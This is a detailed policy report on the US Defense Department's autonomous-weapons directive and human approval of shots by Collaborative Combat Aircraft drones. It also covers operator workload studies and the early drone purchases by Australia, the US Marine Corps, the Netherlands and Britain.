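The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. If an operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage, it is an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon. People often call a weapon "fully autonomous" when nobody can stop it in time, but the directive does not define that as a separate category.

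Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, show them to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected and decide when to fire. The operator may also select a specific group of targets, such as four enemy fighters approaching from the north, but not a general category, such as any fighter of a given model.

The directive requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted before the 2023 revision that this phrase did not appear in Pentagon policy. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither version of the directive explains what level is appropriate. American diplomats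 have argued at UN talks that no single level suits every weapon. That is reasonable, since a ship's crew facing an incoming missile has less time to think than officers planning a strike for the next day, but without a fixed level the standard is hard to fail.

The testing rules are more specific, and they apply on every acquisition route, including the middle tier. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, look for unexpected behaviour and confirm that engineers can reprogram the software quickly. The controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. The directive calls for unintended attacks to be reduced to "acceptable levels" but sets no maximum error rate. It makes the Pentagon's research chief responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds. The Air Force has not published any threshold for the CCA.

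Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development: the Pentagon's policy chief, its research chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and takes account of risks to bystanders. Before troops can use the weapon, the policy chief and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the acquisition chief. They then review test results, training and whether engineers can correct unwanted behaviour fast enough. DOT&E has a representative on the group that supports these officials, but no vote.

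Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt if they defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones against "materiel" (equipment rather than people). A third exemption covers autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-physical means against equipment, which seems to include radar jamming. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review for other weapons "in cases of urgent military need", a provision that the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic criticises. A weapon that receives a waiver must still undergo testing and a legal review.

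The Air Force describes the CCA as semi-autonomous, which would exempt it from the senior review. The directive calls for officials to document that conclusion before formal development and again before fielding. Since the June 2026 contracts paid for engineering development, the first document should already exist, but the Air Force has not published one. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

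### One engagement, step by step

Suppose a fighter pilot sends a CCA ahead to look for enemy aircraft.

The pilot decides where the CCA should search. Under the semi-autonomous label, the pilot cannot tell the aircraft to shoot down every enemy fighter in the area, because the software would then select the targets.

**Search.** Mission autonomy chooses the route and points the sensors. No human decision is needed unless the pilot wants to change the task.

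The software can suggest that a contact is hostile, and a person decides whether to accept that. The Air Force has not said what the person sees. A pilot could check the suggestion against a radar track and its history, but would mostly have to trust the software if the screen showed only a red symbol. The Air Force also has not said whether a second sensor or another aircraft must confirm the identification.

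Air Force policy requires a person to approve the release of a weapon, as an operator did in the July 2026 missile test. The Air Force has not made public whether one approval covers one missile or several, how long an approval lasts, or whether the pilot can withdraw it.

The Air Force's policy is stricter than the directive because it requires approval of each shot. The directive lets software decide when to fire once an operator has selected the target, so the CCA would still count as semi-autonomous if the Air Force dropped that requirement.

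Once an AIM-120 missile switches on its own radar, nobody chooses what it homes in on. The directive still treats such a missile as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that only the selected target is in the radar's view.

If the radio link fails before a person approves the shot, the CCA should not fire. The public rules are less clear about a link that fails after approval. The 2012 directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft that had lost communications from attacking targets an operator had not already selected. The 2023 directive omits that sentence, but the definition of "semi-autonomous" has the same effect. Neither version stops the aircraft from continuing an attack on a target the pilot selected before the link failed. The 2023 directive does require a weapon to break off or request new instructions if it cannot finish the attack within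 the intended time and area. The Air Force has not published the CCA's instructions for this situation.

### How well people supervise drones

In an October 2025 test by General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and the electronics company L3Harris, the pilot of a single-seat F-22 used a cockpit tablet to direct an MQ-20, a jet drone that General Atomics has long used for autonomy tests. Like the later F-22 flight with an FQ-44, this tested the connection between the aircraft more than the pilot's ability to direct the drone. The Air Force does not appear to have published error rates or workload measurements for pilots directing CCAs.

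Older simulator experiments are more informative about the general problem. *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity in the Supervisory Control of Multiple Simulated Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002) describes an experiment in which 12 people looked for targets with one, two or four simulated drones. The participants controlled the drones manually, approved each of the software's proposals, or let the software go ahead unless they objected. For some participants, the software's advice was wrong 5% of the time. Participants performed clearly better when they approved each proposal than under either alternative. This supports the Air Force's present policy, though a simulator study of 12 people is weak evidence about pilots in combat.

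Operators have trouble supervising larger numbers of vehicles, even highly automated ones. Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. With 16 missiles, their performance and situational awareness were both significantly worse. The researchers suggested that performance drops once an operator is busy about 70% of the time.

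That threshold gives a rough idea of how many CCAs one pilot could manage. If each drone needs a decision every two minutes and each decision takes 20 seconds, two drones would keep the pilot busy a third of the time and four would keep the pilot busy two-thirds of the time, just below the threshold. But a fighter pilot also has to fly, watch for threats and talk to other crews, so the real limit might be two or three. A pilot given more drones will probably approve requests faster, with less checking.

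Even a pilot with enough time may come to trust the software too much. Suppose the software proposes a friendly or civilian aircraft as a target once in 200 proposals, and the pilot catches nine of every ten mistakes. One proposal in 2,000 then leads to a wrongful attack. If engineers reduce the software's mistakes to one in 1,000 proposals, but the pilot, now used to seeing correct proposals, catches only half of them, the rate is still one in 2,000. Testers therefore need to measure the pilot and the software together, and to include deliberate mistakes in exercises to see whether pilots notice them.

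Human approval can fail to prevent a mistaken attack. During the 2003 Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. A person approved the launch but had little time or independent information with which to question the computer.

### Widening permission in stages

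An air force can hand over decisions gradually, as it can buy aircraft gradually. It could start by using the CCA only as a scout and let the software do more as evidence builds up. The Air Force has not announced a plan of this kind. On a plain reading of the directive, the stages might look like this:

| What the aircraft may do | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Search and report while unarmed | Outside the directive | No |
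| Fire when a person selects the target and approves the shot | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attack a particular formation that a person has selected, choosing when to fire | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Shoot at missiles approaching a crewed fighter unless the pilot stops it | Operator-supervised | Probably not, because of the defensive exemption |
| Attack any enemy aircraft in a set area unless the pilot stops it | Operator-supervised | Yes |
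| Attack any enemy aircraft in a set area with no working link | Autonomous, with nobody able to stop it | Yes |

The Air Force could gather evidence for a wider permission while it still uses the narrower one. In exercises, testers know what every aircraft is, so they can record each target the software proposes and each decision the pilot makes, and count the mistakes in both. By the rule of three used earlier for crashes, 3,000 proposals without a mistake would show with 95% confidence that the software's error rate is below about one in 1,000. If each sortie produces ten proposals, that would take 300 sorties.

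Frequent updates again limit the data available on each version of the software. In the earlier example, a first lot of 20 aircraft flew about 150 sorties in the four weeks that each version was in use, which would produce only 1,500 proposals. The Air Force could collect more by leaving the target-identification code unchanged for several months while engineers update the rest, as long as they can show that the other changes do not affect target identification.

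Permissions should also depend on where the aircraft is. Over empty ocean in wartime, the software may have little to confuse with an enemy fighter. Near an airline route, a mistake could kill hundreds of people, and results from the ocean would be poor evidence that the software could avoid such a mistake.

A wider permission is easier to reverse than an aircraft order, because a commander can withdraw it the same day without breaking a contract. It becomes harder to reverse once the force depends on it. If the Air Force assigns six CCAs to each pilot because pilots no longer have to approve each use of weapons, it cannot go back to individual approvals without finding more pilots or grounding some of the CCAs.

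### When an update changes the category

Suppose the Air Force has 100 FQ-44s in service and installs software that lets them attack any enemy aircraft in a chosen area. The jets look the same, but the Air Force now has 100 autonomous weapons. None of the reviews attached to a production lot takes place, because it has ordered no new jets.

The directive requires the full senior review for an autonomous weapon made by modifying a non-autonomous one, before formal development of the change and again before fielding. A later update to an approved autonomous version needs a new review if the weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment differ enough to fall outside that approval.

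The weakness is that somebody has to recognise the change and report it. That duty falls first on the Air Force, which also wants the new capability. The advisory group can say whether a weapon needs senior approval, but only when the Air Force asks. Lawyers must review modifications, but their job is to decide whether the weapon is lawful, and an autonomous weapon may well be lawful. Regional commanders need approval to use or modify weapons in ways that go beyond the exemptions, but they may not know what an update has changed.

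Testing after an update is probably the best chance of catching a new mode in which software selects targets. Once a weapon has finished its initial operational test, testers must check whether changes have damaged safety features or added new "operating states", and DOT&E can order a further test of the whole system. But squadrons may receive CCAs before the initial test is finished. Until it is, the directive relies on a more general duty to monitor changes and on DOT&E, which has far fewer staff than it had in early 2025.

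The directive gives Congress no part in this process. Separate laws require the Pentagon to tell Congress about changes to the directive and to report approvals of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither report would alert Congress to the updated CCA if the Air Force kept describing it as semi-autonomous.

Some updates would be harder to classify. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt only if they have no mode in which they are "intended" to function autonomously. Just Security points out that some weapons can already operate with full autonomy but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. If CCA software could select its own targets but a setting prevented it from doing so, the aircraft's legal category might depend on who could change the setting.

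A gradual change could cause the same difficulty. A pilot selects a formation of four aircraft, which then mixes with another group, and the software must work out which four the pilot meant. If it has kept the four radar tracks, it is carrying out the pilot's choice, but if it has lost them and picks the four most likely aircraft, it is arguably choosing targets itself. An update that made the software more likely to guess would not look like a new weapon to anyone reading a list of software changes.

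The defensive exemptions could matter even more. An update might let a CCA shoot at whatever was attacking it or a nearby fighter, with a pilot able to intervene. That would make the CCA an autonomous weapon, but the exemptions might still spare it the senior review. Much would depend on whether a crewed enemy jet counts as "materiel", a term the directive leaves the Pentagon's dictionary to define. The exemptions also require supervision, so the CCA would not qualify if jamming kept the pilot from intervening.

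The Air Force could make unnoticed changes to the weapon-release check less likely by putting it in a separate part of the software that mission autonomy suppliers cannot alter. The aircraft would fire only after receiving a valid approval for a particular target. Any change to the check would trigger a review. The existing boundary between flight autonomy and mission autonomy shows that such separation is practical. The Air Force has not said whether the CCA's release check works this way.

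### Should a person approve every shot?

People who want a human to decide every shot argue that a person may notice something the software was never trained to recognise, and that someone must be answerable for a killing. They can also argue that a faulty update might cause every CCA to mistake the same airliner for a bomber on the same day, while pilots are unlikely all to make the same mistake at once.

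Others think human supervision is enough, or that requiring a person to approve each shot could lose a war. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, told the *New York Times* in 2023 that whether people make individual decisions could be the difference between winning and losing. An enemy who knows that a CCA needs approval for each shot has a strong reason to jam its radio. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that some senior defence leaders have said the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

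The jamming argument is serious, but it does not justify letting software choose targets without restriction. A pilot who expects to lose the link could select a particular formation and authorise an attack on it within the next five minutes. That would stay within the semi-autonomous category and cover some of the cases that worry commanders, but it would not help against an enemy who appeared after the jamming began. Against such threats, the case for autonomous fire is strongest for defence against incoming missiles, where delay can kill a pilot and there is little else to hit by mistake. It is much weaker for attacks on vehicles or buildings, where an enemy may be hard to tell from a civilian and waiting is often possible.

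A third group wants binding law, because the Pentagon can rewrite or waive its own directive. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put a version of the directive's rules into its draft of the annual defence act, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would write the senior review into law and require weapons to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control. It would also require records of the data and logic used to select targets, and a central record of failures and near misses. These records would help in deciding when to widen a CCA's permissions.

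The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its draft would ban letting the technology decide to launch nuclear weapons, but otherwise mostly regulates how the military uses it. The draft would also rely on DOT&E to check the weapons, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Senator Adam Schiff introduced a separate bill on design and safety requirements, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026). Neither proposal had become law by 8 December.

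National law would not bind other countries, so campaigners also want a treaty. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. By late 2028, when the experts are due to finish, the Air Force will probably have ordered its second CCA lot and may have ordered its third.

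Any treaty would face the same difficulty as the directive. Inspectors can count aircraft and missiles, but a CCA that needs approval for every shot may look identical to one that does not. Inspectors would have to examine the software and be sure nobody changed it after they left, which no air force would readily allow. Records of each attack might be easier to share, but governments would still have to trust that they were complete.

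The United States and China have moved closer in their public positions on human control. After President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. According to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither wording specifies whether a person must approve each shot, since a commander who sends a CCA to attack anything hostile within 50 miles is also involved in the decision.

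## Small purchases by Australia, the US Marine Corps, the Netherlands and Britain

The US Air Force's first lot of 30 or 40 aircraft is small compared with the 500 it wants by 2032, but four other buyers started with far less. Australia ordered a few prototypes and has changed the design between orders. The US Marine Corps bought two drones for experiments. The Netherlands paid the price of two aircraft but does not own either, and Britain stopped before it had built anything. None of the four appears to have published an option, meaning a right to order more aircraft at an agreed price. They have kept the freedom to stop mainly by committing little money at a time.

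### Australia: a new design for each block

Boeing's Australian branch developed the MQ-28 Ghost Bat with the Royal Australian Air Force, and the first one flew in February 2021. The government has paid for it in instalments and announced each one separately.

| Announced | What the money was for | Australian dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A share of the cost of the first prototypes | $40 million |
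| March 2021 | Three more aircraft | $115 million |
| May 2022 | Seven more aircraft | $454 million |
| February 2024 | Three aircraft of an improved design, Block 2, and further development | $399 million |
| December 2025 | Six more Block 2 aircraft, a Block 3 prototype and support | About $1.4 billion |

The early announcements overlapped, and Boeing ended up building eight aircraft of the original design, Block 1. As with the American aircraft, outsiders can't work out the price of one more MQ-28. Boeing's share of the December 2025 package was about A$754 million, or A$126 million for each of the six aircraft, but that contract also pays for designing Block 3.

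A block is a group of aircraft built to the same design. While one block is flying, engineers collect the changes they want and introduce them together in the next, so the design stays fixed while the factory builds each block. Suppose testing shows that a part needs a change costing $1 million on a new aircraft and $4 million on a finished one. A buyer with eight finished aircraft can modify them all for $32 million, or leave them as they are and use them for tests, but a buyer with 150 would pay $600 million to modify them. Northrop Grumman ran into this problem when Global Hawk's design changed during production.

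Block 3 will have an internal weapons bay, which the earlier blocks lack. An air force that had bought 100 aircraft of the first design would find it almost impossible to add one, because other equipment already occupies the space in the fuselage. Australia's two earlier blocks total only 17 aircraft.

However, each design change weakens the evidence from earlier aircraft. Flights by Block 1 aircraft still show a good deal about the engine and the software, but less about how a Block 3 aircraft will handle with its bay doors open. The fleets are also tiny. Nine Block 2 aircraft each flying 200 hours a year would total 1,800 hours. By the rule used earlier for crashes, a year without a loss would show only that the type loses fewer than about 167 aircraft per 100,000 hours. Mechanics must also keep spare parts for more than one version.

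In its best-known test, in December 2025, the MQ-28 destroyed a jet-powered target drone with a missile over South Australia. It flew with a crewed Super Hornet fighter and an E-7A, an airliner-sized radar aircraft. The Super Hornet found and tracked the target and shared the data with the other two aircraft. The MQ-28 moved into position and fired after the E-7A's crew authorised the attack. Unlike the American firings, this test had a real target, but it did not show that the MQ-28 could find a target with its own sensor.

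The government announced the A$1.4 billion package within about a day of the hit. Officials could not have negotiated a contract that large overnight, so they must have prepared it before they knew the result. That is a sensible way to run a gate if a miss would have delayed the signature, but the government has not said that it would have. It had other evidence to rely on, since Boeing and the air force had spent much of 2025 on demonstrations that included flying several aircraft together and having an E-7A operator direct two real MQ-28s and a simulated one.

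The Americans also used the aircraft in 2026, during Exercise Valiant Shield. US air commanders in the Pacific wanted to refine tactics and find out how much it would add to a force (D'Urso, 2026, *MQ-28 Ghost Bat to Take Part in Exercise Valiant Shield 2026*). It flew with an F-15EX fighter and took part in a trial of a forward arming and refuelling point, a temporary site where ground crews service aircraft close to the fighting. Both activities were part of the US Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit's work (D'Urso, 2026, *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield*). The US Air Force was therefore learning from a drone it had not ordered, before either of its own two types had joined a large exercise.

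Boeing says the MQ-28 was the first aircraft of its kind to deploy to a multinational exercise involving several armed services, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Boeing Ghost Bat participates in US exercise* (2026). A buyer would learn more about its reliability from the number of flights planned and completed there, but neither Boeing nor the US Air Force appears to have released those figures.

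The MQ-28 has since dropped its first bomb on a ground target, less than a year after the missile shot (Scanlon, 2026, *Boeing’s MQ-28 Ghost Bat drops its first bomb in strike test*). The test widens the range of jobs Australia could give the aircraft, but mistaken identity is hardest to rule out in this kind of attack, and one successful drop provides almost no evidence about that risk.

Australia has published no schedule of further orders, so it could stop buying without missing one. Each block has needed a new decision and new money. If Block 3 disappoints, the government can keep flying its Block 2 aircraft and buy no more, though it would then have spent well over A$2 billion on a small fleet. Much of that money went on development, which a country that designs its own combat aircraft has to pay for however many it buys.

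### The US Marine Corps: from two Valkyries to a programme

The Marine Corps began with an existing aircraft, the XQ-58 Valkyrie, a jet drone made by the American company Kratos. It takes off from a rail with the help of rockets and lands by parachute, so it needs no runway. At the end of 2022 the Marines ordered two, with sensors and weapons equipment, for about $15.5 million, or about $7.75 million each. That is less than a third of the $25 million used in this report for a CCA.

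The Marines wanted to know how useful such an aircraft would be for reconnaissance, electronic support for crewed aircraft, jamming air defences alongside the F-35B fighter, and adding to fighter patrols. Their first aircraft flew from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in October 2023, as part of a series of six planned flights. The results were to inform the requirements for a later programme, the Marine Air-Ground Task Force Uncrewed Expeditionary Tactical Aircraft (MUX TACAIR).

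A buyer can reasonably decide what to ask for after six flights, but can tell little about reliability. By the formula used earlier for missions, six successes in six attempts would show with 90% confidence only that the aircraft succeeds more than about 68% of the time. The Marines could accept this because they were spending $15.5 million and had not committed to buying more Valkyries.

MUX TACAIR has since become a funded programme. In January 2026 Northrop Grumman announced that the Marines had chosen it to fit a Valkyrie with its mission equipment and software, under a two-year agreement worth about $230 million, roughly 15 times the price of the first two aircraft.

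The Marine Corps does not appear to have said publicly which findings justified the larger sum. It has described some of what the Valkyries did, such as working with F-35Bs, but has not published how often they succeeded or what standard they had to meet. Kratos has developed a version with wheels, which suggests that rocket launches and parachute landings did not suit every use. Recovering an aircraft from wherever it comes down and repacking its parachute would slow a unit that wanted to fly several times a day. But neither the company nor the Marines have said that the experiments led to the wheeled version.

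The Northrop Grumman deal is an "other transaction", a type of agreement that frees the Pentagon from many of its usual purchasing rules. US law lets the Pentagon follow a prototype agreement with a production contract, without a new competition, if it chose the companies competitively and they completed the prototype project successfully. The law does not define success, so what counts as success depends on the agreement. Demanding requirements would give the Marines a meaningful test before production, but if the company only has to deliver the aircraft and fly it, the agreement could lead to a large order on very little evidence.

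The Marines have kept some alternatives to the Valkyrie. General Atomics said in early 2026 that the Marines would use its YFQ-42A to evaluate mission equipment for the programme. Aviation Week's *Spending Docs Identify Anduril Role In Marine Corps CCA* reports that Anduril also has a role in developing the Marine version of the CCA. All three companies, including the Valkyrie's maker, therefore have some reason to expect an order. The Marines may also benefit from the Air Force's much larger number of test flights, especially if they choose one of the Air Force's two aircraft. The Valkyrie would need more evidence of its own, but it is cheap enough that the Marines could afford to lose several in testing.

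### The Netherlands: paying for the test results

The Netherlands became the first European country whose air force formally joined the American CCA programme. Gijs Tuinman, then the junior defence minister, signed a letter of intent in Washington on 16 October 2025, according to The Aviationist's *Netherlands Joins U.S. Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* (2025). The Dutch had assumed they could take part by buying two test aircraft. The Americans instead asked for a payment equal to the price of two in return for test data and analyses, and all the aircraft would stay American property. The defence ministry explained this in April 2026 in its answers to questions from members of the lower house, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026).

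American officials described the same deal as a purchase. The U.S. Air Force's announcement of 23 April, *USAF, Netherlands formalize partnership on Collaborative Combat Aircraft development*, called it a partnership "to acquire prototype Collaborative Combat Aircraft". A spokesperson said the two aircraft could be YFQ-42As, YFQ-44As or one of each, and would go to the Experimental Operations Unit in Nevada, where Dutch airmen will learn to operate them (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Netherlands Funds Two CCAs in New Partnership with US Air Force*). The two accounts are compatible if Dutch money pays for two aircraft that the United States owns. In an internal note, Dutch officials wrote that it was wrong but understandable to believe the country was buying test aircraft (Ministerie van Defensie's *Feitelijke vragen van de vaste commissie voor Defensie*, 2026).

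The distinction affected how much say parliament had. The Dutch defence ministry normally has to inform parliament before it buys equipment worth more than €50 million, and members had also asked for notice before each purchase from outside the European Union. The ministry argued that neither applied, because it was acquiring knowledge rather than equipment. It told parliament anyway, 20 days before the American offer expired.

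#### What the payment reveals about the price

Both governments treat the cost of the American prototypes as confidential, but the Dutch papers also allow a rough estimate. *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Defensie* (Ministerie van Defensie, 2026), a letter of 19 March, put the cost of taking part at €50 million to €100 million. The ministry later said it should have used its current reporting band of €50 million to €250 million, but it did not say that the cost had risen. If the payment equals the price of two aircraft, the original range implies €25 million to €50 million per prototype, or about $29 million to $58 million at $1.15 to the euro.

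According to an internal note of December 2025, Ministerie van Defensie's *Verzoek PvdA-GL om nadere toelichting op besluit om aansluiting te zoeken*, officials had reserved €67.5 million within MOBIUS, a Dutch research project on uncrewed aircraft. If all of it went on the American payment, each prototype would cost about $39 million. This is consistent with the US Air Force's statement that the production aircraft meet or beat a goal of roughly $30 million, since prototypes usually cost more and the reserve may cover other things. But the $39 million figure is a reason to be wary of estimates well below $25 million for the first lot.

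#### What a small ally gains

Suppose the Netherlands had bought two aircraft and flown them at home for 200 hours a year each. After a year without a crash, it would know only that the loss rate was below 750 per 100,000 hours. If it can instead see the results from 40 American aircraft, each flying the same hours, a year without a crash would lower that limit to about 38. The Dutch would also not have to maintain two unfamiliar jets or find airspace to test them in.

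The timing also lets the Dutch see what happens to the early American lots before they decide whether to buy any aircraft. MOBIUS runs until the end of 2030, and the ministry expects the American arrangement to last at least as long. To have 500 aircraft in service by 2032, the US Air Force will need to order nearly all of them by the end of 2030. The Netherlands therefore gets some of the benefit of a small first order, while the United States takes the financial risk of buying the fleet.

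The ministry gave more practical reasons. It said the American programme was well ahead of Europe's and, unlike the European alternatives, would allow a drone to work with the F-35s that the Dutch already fly. Two European fighter projects that may include drones were still at an early stage and offered no comparable research programme to join. Members of parliament objected that Airbus was planning test flights in 2026 and hoped to give the German air force a working capability in 2029. The ministry replied that joining the Americans did not prevent it from working with others.

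#### What it cannot control

The Dutch accepted the cost before they had settled what they would get for it, although a buyer has more bargaining power before it signs than afterwards. Members of parliament asked whether TNO and NLR, two Dutch research institutes taking part, could store the data on their own computers, use it for other research, or share what they learned with European partners. They also asked who would own the institutes' analyses and whether the United States could cut off access. The ministry answered that a later "project arrangement", due in mid-2026, would deal with these matters, but it did say that the Dutch could use knowledge gained through the institutes in a European programme.

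The Netherlands can leave if it pays cancellation costs, but those costs and the permitted grounds for leaving are confidential, according to *Vragen van het lid Dassen* (Dassen and Boswijk, 2026), an exchange between an opposition member and Tuinman's successor, Derk Boswijk. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether leaving would save most of the money or almost none.

Software is the largest uncertainty. The US government owns the A-GRA standard but plans to license the programs themselves from companies. Boswijk seems to have confused the two when he told parliament that the software had an open architecture and belonged to the US government, not to the companies. If the Dutch air force bought FQ-44s, it would need its own licence or its own program. Boswijk said the Netherlands could develop software with Dutch and European companies, in line with an international declaration on responsible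 military AI that the Dutch have signed. The common standard makes this possible in principle, but the Dutch would still need test aircraft, technical details of how each jet responds, and American permission to install the program.

The Dutch also have little influence over what the tests examine. The US Air Force is preparing mainly for a war in the Pacific, with long flights over open sea. A Dutch commander would want to know how the aircraft performs in crowded European airspace, where there are many more civilian aircraft that it could mistake for a target. Dutch airmen at the Experimental Operations Unit can ask for flights that test this, but the Americans own the aircraft and decide how to use them.

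The payment also did not buy a place in the production queue. The ministry stressed that the country was not obliged to buy American CCAs later, and that any purchase would go through the normal procedure. The Americans have not published any promise to sell aircraft at a particular price or by a particular date. An ally that wants 20 aircraft may have to wait while the US Air Force is trying to reach 500. An order in 2031 might come at a better time, when the first American orders are running down and the factories need new orders.

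#### A gate for the sixth F-35

The Dutch have been unusually open about one thing that would affect a later purchase. In December 2025 the defence ministry said that it would not immediately order the sixth of a group of additional F-35s, and would first find out whether an uncrewed aircraft could replace it. The ministry planned a "validation" with manufacturers or partner countries by the second half of 2026, and would use the result as a criterion for deciding whether to order the fighter (Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2025)).

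This gate has a public date and, unlike most, a poor result for the drone would lead to buying the crewed aircraft. Its weakness is that the validation concerns whether a company or government is ready to cooperate on innovation, and does not require a drone to do any part of an F-35's work in a test. It is also unclear how much the CCA data will count in the decision, because the ministry told parliament in April that the sixth F-35 was separate from the American research programme and had its own budget.

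Dutch politicians and companies have meanwhile pushed for a European aircraft. On 2 July 2026 Dassen (2026), in *Motie van het lid Dassen*, proposed that the government inform parliament in a separate letter before taking any further steps in the American programme. Dassen argued that the country could not credibly build a European alternative while investing millions in an American one. A month later the head of the aircraft-parts maker GKN Fokker said Dutch industry, led by his company, would develop a drone to support the F-35 and was discussing a production line with the ministry (Nieuws.nl's *Nederlandse luchtvaart* (2026)).

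The motion's argument is weaker if the American data helps Dutch engineers design their own aircraft, as the ministry hopes. Flight results from two finished designs could save them expensive mistakes. Their use of the data depends on the project arrangement, because the United States may not want data from General Atomics and Anduril to help a competitor.

### Britain: stopping at the drawing board

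Britain stopped at an earlier stage than any of these buyers has reached. Its Lightweight Affordable Novel Combat Aircraft (LANCA) programme began in 2015. In January 2021 the Ministry of Defence gave a team led by Spirit AeroSystems in Belfast a £30 million contract, then worth about $41 million, to design and build a prototype called Mosquito (Jennings (2021)). The team also included Northrop Grumman's British branch and the engineering firm Callen-Lenz, according to Aerospace Testing International's *UK government axes Mosquito teaming UAV development program*. Airforce Technology reported that the aircraft was due to fly by the end of 2023.

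The Royal Air Force cancelled the project on 24 June 2022. It had reached its critical design review, according to AIN's *RAF Will Offer New Contracts For Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2022). In this review, engineers check that a detailed design is ready to build. It is usually the last chance to stop cheaply, because the next stage requires tooling and parts.

The ministry does not appear to have published how much it had spent by then. The amount was probably well below £30 million, because that was the value of the whole contract and the air force decided not to build or flight-test the aircraft, as Osborne reported in *UK Royal Air Force Halts Mosquito Loyal Wingman Work*. Even the full £30 million would have bought only one or two CCAs.

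Mosquito had not failed a test when the ministry ended it. The ministry said a review of the demonstrator and the wider LANCA programme had found that smaller, cheaper aircraft would probably offer better value, and that it and the companies had agreed on the decision (BBC's *Ministry of Defence*). The air force's own analysis and experiments, run alongside the design work, informed what it called a "change of direction" (Jennings 2022). Its other projects included Alvina, which tested swarms of small drones.

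Mosquito might have met its specification, and so passed a gate based only on its own results, yet still been the wrong aircraft to buy. The RAF could see this because it was paying for evidence about the alternatives at the same time. Wargames similarly led the US Air Force to reconsider an expensive, stealthy design for its second generation of CCAs.

Britain also found it easy to stop because few people depended on the project. No factory was producing the aircraft, no squadron was waiting for it and the companies were willing to end the work. If the ministry had ordered 50 aircraft at the outset to encourage investment, cancelling the project after the same review would have meant closing a production line in Belfast.

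The head of the Royal Air Force said the service had learned a "huge amount" from Mosquito. It may have learned a good deal about design, cost and what it needed from such an aircraft, but because Mosquito never flew, it could not have learned how the aircraft performed in flight, how well its software worked in the air or how much maintenance it needed. Australia spent far more on its MQ-28, which first flew a month after Britain signed the Mosquito contract, and now has several years of flight results.

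On 31 October 2022 the ministry announced a follow-on project to bring low-cost drones into service faster than Mosquito, using lessons from both Mosquito and Alvina (Jennings (2022)). In 2024 the air force published a strategy that divided its future drones into three tiers: disposable aircraft, attritable ones, and more expensive ones built to survive. StormShroud, announced in May 2025, was the first to enter service. It is a small propeller drone that jams enemy radar to protect crewed fighters. The initial investment was £19 million.

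StormShroud, a jammer, supports the ministry's argument that a smaller aircraft can do a useful job for less money. But it took two and a half years from the start of the follow-on project. It also cannot keep up with a fighter or carry a missile, so Britain still had no equivalent of the aircraft it had cancelled. In 2025 the ministry began looking again at a jet drone, this time one that could fly from the Royal Navy's aircraft carriers. Cancelling Mosquito may not save money in the end if Britain has to pay for much of its design work again.
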